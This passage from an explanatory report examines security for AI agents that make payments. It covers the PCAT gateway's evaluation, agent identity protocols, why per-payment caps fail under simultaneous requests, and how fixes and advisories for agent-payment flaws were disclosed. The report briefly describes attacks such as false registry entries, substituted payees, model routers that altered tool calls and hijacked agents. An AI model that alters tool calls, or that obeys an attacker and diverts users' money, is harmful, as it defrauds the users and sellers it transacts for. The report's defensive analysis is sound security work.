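The two checks most specific to agent commerce also depend on other organizations. Registries have to sign their replies before PCAT can verify them, and sellers need identities that a resolver can find. An operator can use the other three checks immediately. But until registries and sellers make these changes, the gateway cannot reliably stop a false registry entry or a substituted payee, which are among the most direct ways to divert an agent's money.

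PCAT produced no false alarms on 10,000 benign requests, so the true false-alarm rate for similar traffic is probably below 0.04%. Louck used 1,000 requests in each of ten categories, such as ordinary page requests, form submissions and authorized tool calls. No category consisted of registry replies or requests with DID proofs, so the result gives little evidence of how often PCAT would block an honest registry that made a mistake with its signature or an honest seller whose identity document was unavailable.

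Signature verification on registry replies was the slowest check Louck timed, with a median of 0.21 milliseconds on a laptop. Authorizing a tool call took 0.08 milliseconds, and an ordinary request took 0.015. The gateway handled between 5,100 and 5,500 requests a second whether one agent or 100 were using it. The timings exclude network delay and the DID check, which could take much longer than the others when it has to fetch a document from the web because it has no stored copy.

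A gateway that sees all of an agent's traffic is an attractive target, like the model routers that altered tool calls. Louck found and fixed more than ten bugs in PCAT through self-review, including one that could let an unsigned registry reply through with only an alert. Louck recommends an independent review before anyone deploys PCAT.

### What agent identity schemes prove

Several organizations are developing ways for agents to identify themselves, but most of this work helps sellers recognize agents. The weather agent also needs to recognize the right seller. If a false registry sends it to an attacker's server, the agent can sign its request correctly and still pay the attacker.

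Web Bot Auth is an IETF working group on identifying automated web traffic. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes its protocol, which was still a draft in September. An agent's operator publishes public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request and includes that address, and the receiving site fetches the keys and verifies the signature. The web address becomes the agent's identifier, so the operator can replace the keys without losing the reputation attached to the address.

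A valid signature shows that someone with one of the published keys signed part of the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is honest or whether it has permission to do what it asks. The draft also provides no way to identify the human user or prove that the user delegated authority. An operator with a bad reputation can start again at a new address.

The signature must cover at least the name of the receiving site and the address of the agent's keys. Meunier and Major warn that someone who observes a request could reuse its signature for a different request to the same site until the signature expires, and they recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. An agent can also sign the page address, the type of request and a hash of its contents. Without these additions, a shop that treated the signature as permission to buy would in effect be accepting a bearer credential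 for up to a day.

A site must also record which web address supplied each key. If it looks up keys without their addresses, it may attribute an agent's request to an unrelated operator, who would have no way to notice or prevent the error.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds an approval process to the same kind of signature. Merchants check signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents (VentureBeat, *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*). The check shows that an approved agent signed the request and that nobody has altered the signed parts. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* presents this as a way to tell legitimate agents from malicious bots.

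When Visa introduced the protocol in October 2025, it said an agent can send three kinds of information: its intention to view or buy a product, whether the merchant already knows the consumer, and, optionally, payment data. The agent states its own intention, so that statement alone can't show that the user wanted the purchase. Approving an agent also doesn't protect a merchant if an attacker misleads the agent or takes it over. The initial specifications apply to Visa's network.

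Mastercard's Verifiable Intent deals more directly with what the user approved. Mastercard developed it with Google and released it as open source in March 2026. The project's documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent*, describes two modes. In immediate mode, the user confirms the final purchase and the agent only forwards the signed record. In autonomous mode, the user sets limits, and the agent creates a checkout within them and adds its own signed record of it. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes the system as usable across different agent protocols, wallets and payment networks.

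Louck and colleagues classify Verifiable Intent as proof after the event, useful in a dispute but unable to prevent a bad purchase. This seems too narrow. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* explains that, when an agent acts alone, the record can help a merchant decide whether to ask for more confirmation before completing a sale. Asking could stop some unauthorized purchases. The record still can't show that the user understood the limits, or that the agent chose a good product within them.

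The project's documentation also puts key management and dispute resolution outside its scope. Key management matters because a thief with the user's key could create valid approvals. The signed records provide evidence in a dispute, but a bank or card network still has to decide who pays.

NIST is at an earlier stage. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft concept paper from 5 February, consists mostly of questions, such as whether an agent should keep one identity or receive a new one for each task, and how organizations should issue, update and revoke its keys. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST's cybersecurity center plans a project to demonstrate possible answers. NIST staff have continued the work in a series of posts, including Fisher's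 *Back to the Future* (2026), from August, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), from late October.

### Why a limit on each payment does not limit the total

Limits on an agent's wallet can reduce losses even when the agent has identified the wrong seller. Cloudflare plans to let account owners create a separate wallet for each agent and set an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum transaction size. The model can't raise these limits, so they hold even when it reasons badly. A company might, for example, give each employee $100 a week for AI services and require an authorized person to approve anything beyond that.

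A cap on each payment does not limit total spending, because it does not limit the number of payments. The $1 default cap that x402's clients now apply to each payment has this weakness. An allowance is meant to limit the total, but it works only if the wallet subtracts each payment before approving the next.

Suppose an agent has a $10 allowance and a $4 transaction limit, and it requests five $4 payments at the same time. If the wallet checks all five before subtracting any of them, they all pass, for a total of $20. As with other payment races, the remedy is to reserve the money in the same step as the check. InfoQ reports that Cloudflare has not published how its allowance handles simultaneous payments.

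The wallet's balance may provide a last barrier, but it can also shift the loss to sellers. If the wallet in this example holds only $10, it can cover two of the five x402 payments. The other three fail at settlement, and any seller that delivered before settlement goes unpaid.

Even an accurate total leaves out rules about how payments relate to each other. InfoQ gives three such rules that companies tend to want:

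- The agent must find a vendor in an approved catalog before paying it.
- Having bought something from one vendor, the agent must wait an hour before buying the same thing from another.
- Someone must approve the first payment to any merchant the agent has not used before.

Enforcing these rules requires a record of the agent's past actions and, to catch duplicate purchases, of what it bought. A wallet that receives only an amount and an address cannot detect that two payments are for the same weather report. InfoQ found that wallet providers generally offer fixed limits and leave the rest to the application. The developer has to write the remaining rules in ordinary code and keep the record outside the model's control.

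### Patches, advisories and disclosure

How quickly a fix reaches users depends on who runs the faulty software. Asana could fix its MCP server for every customer at once because it operated the server. A fix to a software development kit takes longer to reach users because each developer has to install the new version and release an updated product. Sample code is even harder to correct because a company that copied it may not follow later changes.

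In August 2026, the x402 Foundation fixed V12's three critical flaws within six days of the report, but developers had little chance to learn why they should upgrade. The Hacker News found that, by 23 October, the foundation had published no security advisory for the flaws and its changelogs did not identify the fixes as security-related.

Automated tools use advisories to warn developers. npm's audit tool checks the packages in a JavaScript project against a database of known flaws, and PyPI, the main Python package registry, lists known vulnerabilities for each release. On 23 October, neither showed a warning for the last x402 versions before the fixes, so a developer who relied on these tools would have seen no reason to replace an unsafe client.

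V12's public account appeared 65 days after the fixes. Maintainers sometimes delay an advisory to give users time to upgrade before attackers learn about a flaw, but that reasoning is weak here because the changes were already visible in public code and users had no special reason to install them. The oatpp-mcp flaw had the reverse problem, as its advisory warned users but listed no mitigation.

Sellers that use an outside facilitator have even less control. They can update their own x402 software, but the facilitator's operator has to install the fix that rejects Solana token approvals. That one update, though, protects every seller the operator serves.

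A report can also stall before it produces a fix. Google's reward program, for example, declined Louck's AP2 findings, placing them in its OT2 and OT3 tiers. Louck also lists three GitHub security advisories filed separately from the program. Because the program declined the findings, a company building on the sample code can't assume Google will fix the flaws, which may still be harmful.

Google accepted the related report on credential lookup, but its reward panel had not yet made a decision when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper, and the product-selection attack was still under separate review. They argue that Google would be accepting the exposure as normal behavior if it decided not to fix any of these problems.

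Louck gave all three developers 90 days before releasing full technical details, with the embargo due to end on 4 October. The benchmark and PCAT were public from July, but Louck held back the flaws' exact locations in the code and the programs that exploit them. Such a deadline gives developers time to prepare a fix and limits how long users remain uninformed.

Louck's account of the developers' responses ends in July, so it doesn't show whether CoralOS or Fetch.ai fixed the remaining flaws before the deadline. From 4 October, anyone still running the affected versions had to assume that attackers could get the missing details.
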